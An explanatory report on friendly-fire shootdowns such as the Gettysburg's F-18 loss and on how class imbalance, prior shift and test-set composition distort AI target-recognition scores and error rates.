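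People on the cruiser Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two returning jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. The cruiser fired two missiles within about a minute. The second jet's crew used the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

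Someone in the air radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators acknowledged that some circumstances were outside Hodges's control but held him responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found his decision to fire not "prudent" given the information he had. Crowe had used the same word in 1988 to defend Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes. Both captains acted on a wrong identification that their crews had failed to correct. But the Gettysburg's own group had launched the jets, so Hodges had a much better chance of learning where they were than Rogers had of recognizing an Iranian airliner. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he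 himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

### How equipment faults can imitate an attack

The failed equipment could have misled even a crew with a realistic idea of the base rate. Suppose that IFF and Link 16 each normally fail for 5% of friendly aircraft, and that the failures are independent. Only one friendly aircraft in 400 would then be silent on both. If hostile missiles are always silent, silence on both has a likelihood ratio of 400. A crew that starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a track is hostile would end up with odds of 4 to 1.

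If the ship's own equipment receives neither signal, every friendly aircraft seems silent. The likelihood ratio drops to 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 100. A crew that doesn't know about the fault still reasons as if the ratio were 400.

The Tornado's broken transponder in 2003 endangered only that aircraft, but a fault in the cruiser's receiver or display can make every friendly jet in the air look suspicious at once. This may help explain how the crew came to target three of them.

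The belief that all the jets had landed was worse than a biased base rate because it meant that no friendly aircraft were in the air. An observer certain of that has no reason to interpret any clue, such as a familiar speed or approach path, as a sign of a friendly jet.

Air Force Times quotes the investigators as blaming "expectation and false belief" for the error. They meant the expectation that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew probably also expected more missiles, since the Houthis had been firing them that night, but that is an inference.

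### One expectation for two kinds of track

Crews can form an accurate expectation from months of real attacks and then apply it to the wrong tracks. In the invented example below, a ship's crew sees 20 tracks in one night with no friendly identification.

| Track | Hostile | Friendly | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from the enemy coast | 11 | 1 | 92% |
| Returning to land on the carrier | 0 | 8 | 0% |
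| All tracks | 11 | 9 | 55% |

A crew that expects tracks from the coast to be hostile will nearly always be right, and hesitating over them could lose the ship. If it expects the same of tracks on the landing path, it will be wrong every time. The overall share of 55% fits neither group. A training scenario could match that share exactly and still teach the wrong lesson if all its friendly tracks were easy to recognize and far from the ship.

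Real tracks are harder to sort than this. A missile aimed at a carrier and a jet about to land on it both head toward the carrier, and a jet that has been chasing drones may come back from the same direction as the drones. To tell friendly tracks from hostile ones, a crew needs to know the landing schedule and approach routes. The Gettysburg's crew had missed the planning for that day's attack and had spent little time with the air wing.

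The experience of other ships also suggests that the attacks alone don't explain the shootdown. Navy officers told TWZ that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in sustained combat, and that the IFF fault was not limited to the Gettysburg or to cruisers. So other crews had faced attacks with some of the same faulty equipment. The long separation from the carrier and the mistaken belief that its jets had landed are more specific to the Gettysburg. Because this comparison rests on a single shootdown, it can only suggest which causes mattered most.

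The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. TWZ reports the number of initiatives but not their content, so it is unclear whether any add friendly aircraft to drills.

### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. On the morning of March 2, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM, the U.S. command for the Middle East, gave the first official account in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It said that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the fighters down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six people aboard ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

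Seven months later, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as friendly fire losses without giving a cause. A ground crew may not have been responsible. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that experts who studied images of the incident think a missile from a Kuwaiti F/A-18 hit at least one of the F-15Es. If they are right, a fighter pilot made at least one of the mistakes, and missile crew training has no bearing on that loss.

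No Iraqi aircraft flew in 2003, but CENTCOM says that Iranian aircraft were attacking in 2026, so a Kuwaiti pilot or missile crew had reason to think that an unidentified jet might be hostile. The war was only days old, so months of attacks cannot explain the mistake, although fear or warnings might.

Friendly fire's share of losses again depends on the denominator. Friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es that the United States had lost by September, or 75%. Those three jets make up under 4% of the 81 aircraft, mostly drones, that the Congressional Research Service lists as lost or damaged. Neither percentage measures the risk to an aircraft on a mission, because neither accounts for the number of flights. All three losses happened in a single incident, so they should not count as three independent mistakes.

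On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition. Iranian forces had just launched several drones and missiles toward ships in the area. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had wrongly targeted the jet, so this too appears not to have been a mistake by a ground or ship crew. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and a full investigation is under way.

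The incidents over the Red Sea, Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz all took place during or soon after real attacks. Being attacked could make people quicker to see the next aircraft as hostile, but the timing would be the same if expectations made no difference, because forces fire few weapons when nobody is attacking them.

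## Class imbalance in training data for target recognition

Software trained on examples to recognize targets also learns how common those targets were in the examples, and this affects every score it produces. No one can look up what a crew expects to see, but engineers who know the training proportions can calculate the base rate the software has learned and, under certain conditions, remove its effect.

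### How training proportions enter a score

A classifier takes in an image or a set of measurements and gives each class a score between 0% and 100%. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and training adjusts them to lower a penalty on labeled examples. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the correct class. The average penalty is lowest when each class's score equals its share of similar-looking examples. If 990 of 1,000 similar-looking training examples are hostile, a score of 99% for "hostile" minimizes the average penalty.

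Whoever assembles the data therefore helps to set the score. If the engineers had kept only a tenth of those hostile examples, 99 of the remaining 109 would be hostile and the best score would be 91%, although the objects look the same as before. This is Bayes' rule again, with the training data supplying the starting odds:

odds in the classifier's score = likelihood ratio × odds in the training data

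Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks gives a new track a score of 99% hostile. The training odds were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 99. On a watch with one hostile track for every 4,000 friendly ones, the odds that the track is hostile are 99 to 4,000, or a chance of about 2.4%. A 50% chance would require a likelihood ratio of 4,000, which corresponds to a raw score of about 99.975%.

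| Raw score after balanced training | Likelihood ratio | Chance of hostile at 1 to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 2.4% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 20% |
| 99.975% | about 4,000 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 71% |

A display that rounded to whole percentages would show every score of 99.5% or higher as 100%, even though the corrected chance for those scores ranges from about 5% to nearly 100%.

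An alarm can be justified even when the odds that a target is hostile are less than even. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio only has to exceed 40, which corresponds to a raw score of 97.6%.

A network's score probably cannot be trusted to the third decimal place. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* that deep networks tend to be poorly calibrated after training, meaning their scores do not match how often they are right. A score of 99.975% is also very hard to check, because even in a balanced set only about one in 4,000 objects with that score should be friendly.

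### Too many targets or too few

Class imbalance means that a dataset has unequal numbers of each class, while prior shift means that the class proportions change between training and use. Either can occur without the other. If a quiet watch has 4,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one, a classifier trained on equal numbers of each faces a large prior shift there, even though its training data has no class imbalance. Training data with the same 4,000-to-1 ratio as the watch would be severely imbalanced, but there would be no prior shift.

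A classifier trained on a dataset enriched with targets labels objects hostile too often in the field. If targets are rare in the training data, the classifier misses them too often, partly because it learned a low base rate and partly because it had few examples to learn from. Correcting the proportions helps with the base rate but can't supply the missing examples.

Most machine-learning research on imbalance deals with rare classes and measures imbalance by the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) gives a usual range of 10 to more than 1,000 for real datasets. In radar target recognition, *Energy Score-based Pseudo-Label Filtering and Adaptive Loss* (2024) counts a ratio above 9 as highly imbalanced. The usual goal is a low average error with every class counting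 equally, however rare. This goal suits a catalog of bird species, but when air defense tracks are classified as hostile or non-hostile, it amounts to assuming that half of them are hostile. A method that meets it could therefore make false alarms worse.

Medical researchers have paid more attention to enriched data, because their training sets often contain far more disease than a clinic sees. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, describe a contest to find early neoplasia, abnormal growth that may be cancerous, in images of the esophagus. The organizers released 2,937 normal training images and 158 with neoplasia, a ratio of about 19 to 1, and scored the entries on test images at a ratio of 100 to 1. Eleven teams finished, and several of their methods separated the two kinds of image well overall, but most had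 a low predictive value at the threshold that caught 90% of the neoplasia.

The training mix doesn't directly explain that result. Correcting for the shift from 19:1 to 100:1 divides the odds in every score by about five and leaves the order of the images unchanged. With the hit rate fixed at 90%, the same images would still set off alarms. The methods needed better sensitivity, which no adjustment of the proportions can provide.

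People in Wolfe's experiments partly adjusted to new target frequencies when they got feedback, but a classifier with fixed settings keeps applying the same odds however long targets remain rare. The classifier is easier to correct in one respect, because its training proportions are recorded.

### What the public datasets contain

The training data for fielded weapons is mostly secret, so outsiders have to look at research datasets. Nearly all of these contain overhead images of vehicles, ships or parked aircraft, not air defense tracks, and they may differ from the data military contractors use.

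Many of the images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. The classic set is MSTAR, which American military laboratories collected in the 1990s. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, report that more than half of studies in the field still rely on it. All ten of its vehicle types are military, but they include a truck and a bulldozer as well as tanks. MSTAR also has larger scenes without targets, and *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) describes a detector trained on both large scenes and the small images of vehicles.

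Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It has the opposite gap, because all 40 of its vehicle types are civilian, from small cars to buses and heavy trucks. A drone imaged the vehicles as it flew around them in five kinds of terrain, and the types appear in roughly equal numbers. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports that the published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Every image contains a vehicle, so a classifier trained only on this set gets no examples of empty ground.

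One of the benchmark's tests combines the 40 civilian types with MSTAR's ten military ones, and the best network identified 85.2% of the images correctly. The published accuracy doesn't show how often the network mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one. Even that error rate would be hard to interpret, because the military images come from American flights in the 1990s and the civilian ones from Chinese drones three decades later. A network could separate the two groups by sensor or terrain without learning what makes a vehicle military.

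SARDet-100K is much larger. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SARDet-100K*, made it by merging ten existing datasets. *Enhancing SAR Object Detection with Self-Supervised Pre-training on Masked Auto-Encoders* (2025) lists its six categories as aircraft, ship, car, bridge, tank and harbor. The tables in Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, show that "tank" means an oil tank, not an armored vehicle. The aircraft category includes both airliners and fighters. In *SARChat-Bench-2M* (2025), which uses the same six categories, ships make up 47% of the training examples and cars less than 5%.

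Datasets that include both military and civilian vehicles tend to be small. *AutoDetect* (2025) assembled its own, MilCivVeh, from online sources because large public military datasets are scarce. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) used one with 1,700 drone images. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes a 2006 infrared set that includes a pickup truck and an SUV alongside seven military vehicles, but successive video frames are almost identical, so its image count overstates its variety. For aircraft, *DenoDet* (2024) describes SAR-Aircraft-1.0, whose six named types are all airliners, so any fighters would be under "others".

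| Dataset | Size | Civilian types | Military types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 14,557 images | None | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR | 97,375 distinct images | 40 | None |
| SARDet-100K | 245,653 objects in 116,598 images | Cars, in one category | No separate category |
| MilCivVeh | 2,438 objects in 1,456 images | Cars, in one category | Trucks and tanks |
| SAR-Aircraft-1.0 | 16,463 aircraft | 6 named airliner types | None named |

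These collections contain few empty scenes, but there are some. Tables by Zhou and colleagues list 9,000 images and 6,015 ships for the ship dataset LS-SSDD-v1.0, so at least 2,985 of its images show no ship. Most of the other detection datasets average more than one object per image.

None of these datasets has a "friendly" class. They label targets by type, which doesn't establish allegiance, since Russia and Ukraine have both fielded T-72 tanks. Some researchers drop even the civilian-military distinction. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class so that it could include models trained on civilian images. This is reasonable for finding vehicles, but the output of a detector with only that class can't show whether it has found a bus or a tank.

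Even civilian types can be very unevenly represented. The training data in the *NTIRE 2021 Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge* (2021) has 234,209 sedans and 852 motorcycles, a ratio of 275 to 1. The organizers built in a large prior shift toward the rare class by including 200 of each in the test set. In the ship part of the collection described in *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (2026), more than 70 of the 106 models have fewer than 40 labeled examples.

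### Rebalancing during training

Resampling changes how often each class appears in training. Engineers can discard examples of common classes, or copy or create examples of rare ones. SMOTE, a popular method for creating them, takes an example from a rare class, finds a similar one in the same class, and generates an artificial example at a random point between the two.

Awais, Reggiannini and Moroni (2026), in *Enhancing Foundation Models for Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification via Targeted Oversampling*, tested four variants of SMOTE on a radar dataset with 5,303 cargo ships and only 62 tugs. They applied SMOTE to the numerical embeddings of the images from two pretrained networks, tripling the training examples of the four rarest ship types. The best variant for each network raised macro-F1, an average that gives every class equal weight, from 34.4 to 38.6 for one network and from 25.9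 to 32.3 for the other.

For the second network, the variant with the best average also reduced the score for passenger ships from 7 to zero. The dataset has 66 passenger ships, and a tenth of the data went into the test set, so that score depends on about seven ships. Blending two known passenger ships adds no information about a third kind that nobody has imaged.

Resampling can also make a model overestimate the chance of the rare outcome, a side effect that matters more for air defense. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested resampling on logistic regression, a simpler kind of classifier, in simulations and on ovarian cancer data. Discarding common cases, copying rare ones and SMOTE all caused strong overestimation. None of them improved the models' ability to tell the two groups apart, and moving the threshold gave a similar balance of errors. A review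 of later studies in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* is slightly more favorable. It cites one in which resampling seemed to help some algorithms tell the groups apart, though the models often still predicted too many events.

If an engineer copies the hostile tracks in a realistic dataset until they make up half of it, the result is again a hostile-heavy scenario. Raising the hostile share can still be sensible, because learning from 1,000 hostile tracks at the realistic ratio would require four million friendly ones. But the engineer then has to correct the classifier's scores to reflect the realistic ratio.

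Class weights multiply the penalty for mistakes on a rare class, so a weight of 4,000 has the same average effect as 4,000 copies of each example in that class. If there are few hostile examples, the network may fit their peculiarities. Engineers can also use a weight to reflect how harmful a miss would be, but the score then combines harm with probability, and an operator who reads "90% hostile" can't tell how much of that figure comes from evidence.

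Focal loss reduces the penalty on examples that the network already gets right. It multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the score for the correct class and γ is a number the engineer chooses. If γ is 2, the penalty is multiplied by 0.01 for an example with a score of 90% and by 0.81 for one with a score of 10%. Thousands of easy friendly tracks then contribute little, and training concentrates on the hard ones. It also concentrates on mislabeled tracks, since they look like hard ones.

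Focal loss also distorts the classifier's scores. If 99% of a group of similar training examples are hostile, the score that minimizes the penalty at γ = 2 is about 85%. Correcting that score for a watch with one hostile track for every 4,000 others gives a 0.14% chance that the track is hostile, instead of the true 2.4%. The engineer has to recalibrate the classifier before correcting for the change in proportions.

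### Correcting the scores after training

Logit adjustment removes the effect of class frequencies in the training data directly from a network's scores. A logit is the raw number that a network produces for a class before converting it to a percentage. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) shows that subtracting the logarithm of each class's training share from its logit gives the scores for a setting where all classes are equally common.

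For use on watch, the correction needs one more step, adding the logarithm of each class's share in the field. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of each class, the full correction lowers the log odds of "hostile" by ln 4,000, or about 8.3. Subtraction alone would leave this classifier unchanged. It would make a classifier trained on realistic data worse, because it would raise the prior probability of "hostile" to one half. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes LADE, a method that adjusts to the proportions of the test data, which is closer to what air defense needs.

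Correcting for class imbalance twice is another risk. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compared correction methods on photographs of everyday things, where the most common category had 100 times as many images as the rarest.

| Method | Common categories | Rare categories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 64.3% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
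| Both | 48.7% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

Using both improved accuracy on rare categories but greatly reduced it on common ones. In air defense, friendly aircraft are the common class, so the equivalent mistake would be to call more of them hostile.

The recorded class proportions in the training data may also differ from the effective proportions a network learns. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the effective proportions from the trained network's outputs and uses them for the correction. In 12 comparisons across two image datasets, adding this step to existing methods raised accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points. These small gains suggest that the recorded proportions are usually a decent approximation.

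The best demonstration of the whole procedure comes from Godau and colleagues, who used 30 medical image tasks. They moved networks from balanced development data to test data in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Their correction multiplies all the logits by one number and adds a separate constant to each. It learns these numbers from the development data, reweighted to match the new class proportions. The correction lowered the expected loss from mistakes by an average of 25% compared with leaving the networks unchanged. The most common form of recalibration wasn't enough because it only rescales the logits and can't add or subtract a constant. The correction still worked when the researchers gave it slightly wrong class proportions.

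A ratio of 10 to 1 is far below 4,000 to 1, and Godau and colleagues did not test any ratio that extreme. They also checked 53 papers that had used the same medical data and found that only one mentioned recalibration.

### Estimating the mix in the field

To correct a classifier's scores for use in the field, engineers need to know the proportion of each class there, but nobody labels the tracks on an ordinary watch. Some methods estimate these proportions from unlabeled data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two main approaches. One uses the classifier's known error rates. The other, expectation-maximization, starts with a guess at the proportions, uses it to correct every score, averages the corrected scores to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing much.

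The earlier crew's numbers illustrate the error-rate approach. A classifier with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, facing one hostile track per 4,000 friendly ones, will call about 1.0245% of tracks hostile. Subtracting the 1% that false alarms alone would produce, then dividing by 0.98 (the difference between the hit and false alarm rates), gives 0.025%, the correct share of hostile tracks.

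If the false alarm rate in the field is really 1.1%, the same calculation gives 0.127%, about five times the true share. If it is really 0.9%, the calculation gives a negative number of hostile tracks. Chance also affects the estimate. In 10,000 tracks the classifier would raise about 102 alarms, give or take 10, and only two or three would come from hostile tracks. It would take about 170,000 independent tracks for the number of alarms from hostile tracks to equal the random variation.

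The proportions may also change before the estimate is ready. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that existing estimators typically need a batch of field data and do not handle proportions that keep changing. It proposes updating the estimate with each new example, and its method beat expectation-maximization on handwritten digits and small photographs. But an enemy chooses when to attack, so recent proportions can mislead. An estimate from three quiet weeks would make the classifier less likely to label the first missile of a raid hostile, and one from the raid would make it more likely to mislabel friendly aircraft returning afterward. A commander's forecast could react faster, though the July 4 warning to the Vincennes shows that forecasts can mislead too.

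### When a class changes its appearance

All of these corrections assume that only the class proportions change between training and use. In the notation of *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025), P(X|Y), the probability of each appearance X given the class Y, must stay the same. The corrections replace the training odds but not the likelihood ratio, so they can't fix a likelihood ratio that is wrong.

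Suppose that 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of friendly tracks in the training data show a suspicious pattern, but that in the field, broken transponders and unusual approach routes cause 4% of friendly tracks to show it. The true likelihood ratio is then about 25 instead of 99. With one hostile track for every 4,000 friendly ones, a track that shows the pattern has a 0.6% chance of being hostile. A classifier corrected perfectly for class proportions would still estimate 2.4%, because it would use the ratio of 99 from training.

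The contest on esophagus images also had some of this problem. The training images came from two medical centers and some had compression flaws, while the validation and test images came from 12 centers and had none. Adding difficult friendly examples to a training set may help the classifier learn, but it can also break the assumption, because look-alikes then make up a larger share of the friendly class than they do among real friendly aircraft.

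Radar experiments show how heavily a network can rely on the ground around a vehicle. Shaya blanked out the vehicles in MSTAR images, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and a network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 vehicle types, the figure was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. When Shaya trained a network on images from simple terrain, it got 96.8% right on new images of that terrain but 22.8% among buildings and trees. Hiding the background raised accuracy among buildings and trees to 30.8%.

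The mix of vehicle types changed little in that test, so correcting the proportions would have recovered almost none of the loss. More training on radar images didn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues found that SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, fell from 96.4% under familiar conditions to 19.5% in new scenes. A classifier trained on recordings of air defense exercises could take a similar shortcut. In the Aegis tests of the 1980s, the drones always came from one part of the range, and a network trained on them might learn the direction instead of the drone.

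Class proportions and target appearance often change together between datasets. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on ship images from one satellite and tested them on images from another. One classifier scored 64.5%, the same as the share of cargo ships in the test images. It identified 99.8% of the cargo ships but no tankers or fishing boats.

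The training proportions for that test are in doubt. This paper lists 139 tankers and 1,825 fishing boats in the training dataset, while the oversampling paper by some of the same researchers lists the two counts the other way around. Anyone who corrected the scores with the wrong table would misjudge the share of each type by a factor of 13.

Examples of rare classes are the most likely to look different in use than in training, even when the classes themselves have not changed. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) raises this objection to logit adjustment, arguing that a few training examples cannot cover the variety within a class, so new examples fall outside what the network has learned.

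### Types missing from the training data

The extreme case of class imbalance is a type that is missing from the training data. A standard classifier divides all of its probability among the classes it was trained on, so one trained only on MSTAR would have to label a school bus as one of ten military vehicles. Correcting for class proportions doesn't help, because the classifier has no "school bus" logit to adjust.

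Shaya tested a milder version, in which the training data included every type but not from every angle. Thirty of the 40 types had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the test images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. It labeled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the other 30, where random guessing would give 75%. Shaya suggests that the network associated the test angle itself with those 30 types.

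If the same thing happens with aircraft, a recognition system that uses a library with thorough data on hostile types and patchy data on friendly ones would tend to misidentify friendly aircraft as hostile. Adding more images of the hostile types could make this worse.

Some classifiers can answer "unknown", but they are least reliable on unfamiliar objects that they score with high confidence. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested one on bird species that resembled those it had learned. The classifier accepted 16% of the unfamiliar birds as known species, and 44% of those it scored at 90% confidence or more. Raising the confidence threshold for firing would not remove such cases, because their scores are already high.

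Results on radar data vary with the type left out of training. In the satellite experiment, Awais and colleagues left out one ship type and measured how well several warning signals separated it from the known types, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The best signal reached 88% when tankers were left out in one dataset, but 58% when cargo ships were left out in the other. A common test of uncertainty, which checks whether the classifier's answer stays stable under small random changes to its network, scored close to chance throughout.

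*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) uses data closer to what an air defense radar collects, in the form of range profiles, which record how strongly a target reflects at each distance along the beam. Under jamming, it scored 90.5% on the same scale while accepting 99.75% of known targets. The measured dataset had only three classes, many fewer than a radar would encounter in a real sky.

Shaya proposes a rule that doesn't require a better network. The radar operator knows the viewing angle, so the system can check how close the nearest training image of each candidate type is to that angle and pass the case to a person when the gap is large. In air defense, that person might have only seconds to decide about an aircraft marked "unknown". The jets returning to the Harry S. Truman were marked "unknown" when the Gettysburg fired at them.

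## Test sets and error rates for AI target recognition

Developers evaluate a recognition model on a test set, which consists of labeled examples kept out of training. Several common scores depend on how many examples of each class the set contains, so the same model can score very high on one test set and very low on another.

### One model, three mixes

Suppose a model processes 4,000 tracks a day and labels 90% of hostile tracks and 1% of friendly tracks as "hostile". In the rows below, only the mix of hostile and friendly tracks changes.

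| Hostile share of tracks | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "friendly" | Precision | Average precision | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 50% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 20 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 99% | 47.6% | 85% | 40 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 99.0% | 99.975% | 2.2% | 48% | 40 |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, rises as precision drops sharply, because almost every track is now friendly and the model gets 99% of those right. In the last row, a program that labels every track friendly is more accurate than the model. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly describes an imaginary terrorism predictor that would be 99.99999% accurate but useless, because it always answers that no attack is coming.

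Average precision is a common score for software that finds objects in images. Testers lower the threshold, note the precision at each hit rate from zero to 100%, and take the average. The figures in the table assume the bell curves of signal detection theory. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the hostile share, so 48% in the last row is far better than chance, even though it looks mediocre next to 99.5%.

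The hit rate and the false alarm rate stay at 90% and 1% in every row, because each uses examples of only one class. Anyone who has both can work out the precision for any mix:

precision = (hostile share × hit rate) ÷ (hostile share × hit rate + friendly share × false alarm rate)

If a test report gives accuracy, precision and hit rate (which machine-learning researchers call recall) but leaves out the mix, a reader can still recover it when there are only two classes:

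hostile share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − hit rate) + hit rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

For the first row, this is 0.055 ÷ 0.11, or 50%. The first formula then gives the false alarm rate. The calculation requires all three scores.

Image detectors have no natural false alarm rate, because nobody can count all the places in a picture where a detector correctly reported nothing. Testers count false alarms per image instead. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles and raises one false alarm per ten images. If every test image shows two vehicles, its precision is about 95%. If only one image in 1,000 shows any vehicles, its precision drops to under 2%. Datasets with few empty scenes therefore make detectors look more precise than they would be on a long search.

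The false alarm rate depends on which friendly aircraft are in the test, not on the number of hostile tracks. Suppose a model wrongly flags 0.1% of airliners on normal routes and 10% of friendly jets returning to base. If returning jets make up 1% of the friendly tracks, the overall false alarm rate is about 0.2%. If they make up half, it is about 5%. A single false alarm rate is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows the mix of friendly aircraft the testers chose.

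### What a good ROC curve can hide

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Neither rate depends on the share of hostile tracks, so the curve is the same for all three mixes. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hostile track gets a higher score than a randomly chosen friendly one. With the same bell curves, the model in the table has an area of 99.5%.

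That excellent-sounding figure compares one hostile track with one friendly one. In the last row of the table, there are 3,999 friendly tracks for each hostile one, and some of those will score high by chance. The crew gets a false alarm every 36 minutes and about one real target a day.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers the hit rate. Limiting this model to one false alarm a day requires a false alarm rate of 0.025%, at which the hit rate falls to about 55%. On a ROC plot 10 centimeters wide, that point is 0.025 millimeters from the left edge, less than the width of a human hair. Two models whose curves look identical on the plot could therefore have very different hit rates at that point. Testers can avoid the problem by stretching the left end of the plot or by reporting the hit rate at a fixed number of false alarms per day.

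The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. For this model, it is 94% on the balanced mix and 4% on the last one. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which they rarely are on a real mission. Neither precision nor recall counts correct rejections, which in air defense include airliners that the model does not label hostile. The guidebook adds that both can therefore mislead when correct rejections matter.

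Even well-chosen model scores may not predict how a weapon performs in use. For example, a crew that ignores its 40 daily alarms may miss the one real target that the model caught. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance and recommends revising them as testing goes on.

### How many friendly aircraft a test needs

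Demonstrating a very low false alarm rate requires a large number of friendly examples. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent friendly passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test produces no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n.

A test therefore needs about 123,000 friendly passes without an error to show that a model would wrongly flag fewer than one in 41,000, roughly the number of coalition flights in the 2003 war. The requirement rises to about 195,000 passes if the model makes one error and about 258,000 if it makes two.

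An error rate of one in 41,000 is still a modest standard. A model with exactly that rate, judging each of 41,000 flights once, would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a rate of about one in 800,000, and proving that rate requires 2.4 million error-free passes. Even a model with a true rate of one in 410,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing the smaller test by making at least one error in 123,000 passes.

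All of this assumes independent passes, and repeated looks at one aircraft are not independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 123,000 frames in 68 minutes, but they might all show the same few aircraft. Suppose testers instead record 1,230 aircraft 100 times each. If the model's errors depend entirely on the aircraft, the test amounts to 1,230 trials and can only show that the error rate is below about one in 410. If results for the same aircraft have a correlation of just 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 10.9, and the bound is roughly one in 3,800.

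At 4,000 tracks a day, ordinary air traffic would supply 123,000 passes in a month. But most of these would be airliners on the same few routes, unlike the descending Tornado of 2003. Measuring the false alarm rate for military jets without working transponders requires a separate sample of flown or simulated passes.

Not every test set needs to copy the proportions in the field. At one hostile track per 4,000 friendly ones, a set with 123,000 friendly tracks would have about 31 hostile ones. If the model caught 28 of them, its true hit rate could be anywhere from 74% to 98%. Testers should instead collect enough examples of each class to measure both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, record the mix, and then calculate precision and daily false alarms for the expected traffic. Copying the field proportions matters more for the kinds of aircraft within the friendly class, unless testers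 measure each kind separately and weight the results.

Testers can also make a good result unreliable by reusing the test data. Suppose a model makes three false alarms, the developers fix those three, and the model then makes none on the same test. That result is weak evidence of how the model will handle new aircraft, because the developers had seen the test's answers when they fixed it.

### Simulated aircraft

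Simulation can generate millions of passes, including ones too dangerous to fly, so it seems to solve the problem of having too few test passes. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends it for finding "corner cases", unusual combinations of conditions in which a model performs badly. The guidebook also quotes the Defense Science Board's advice to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then run real tests to see whether the system behaves the same way.

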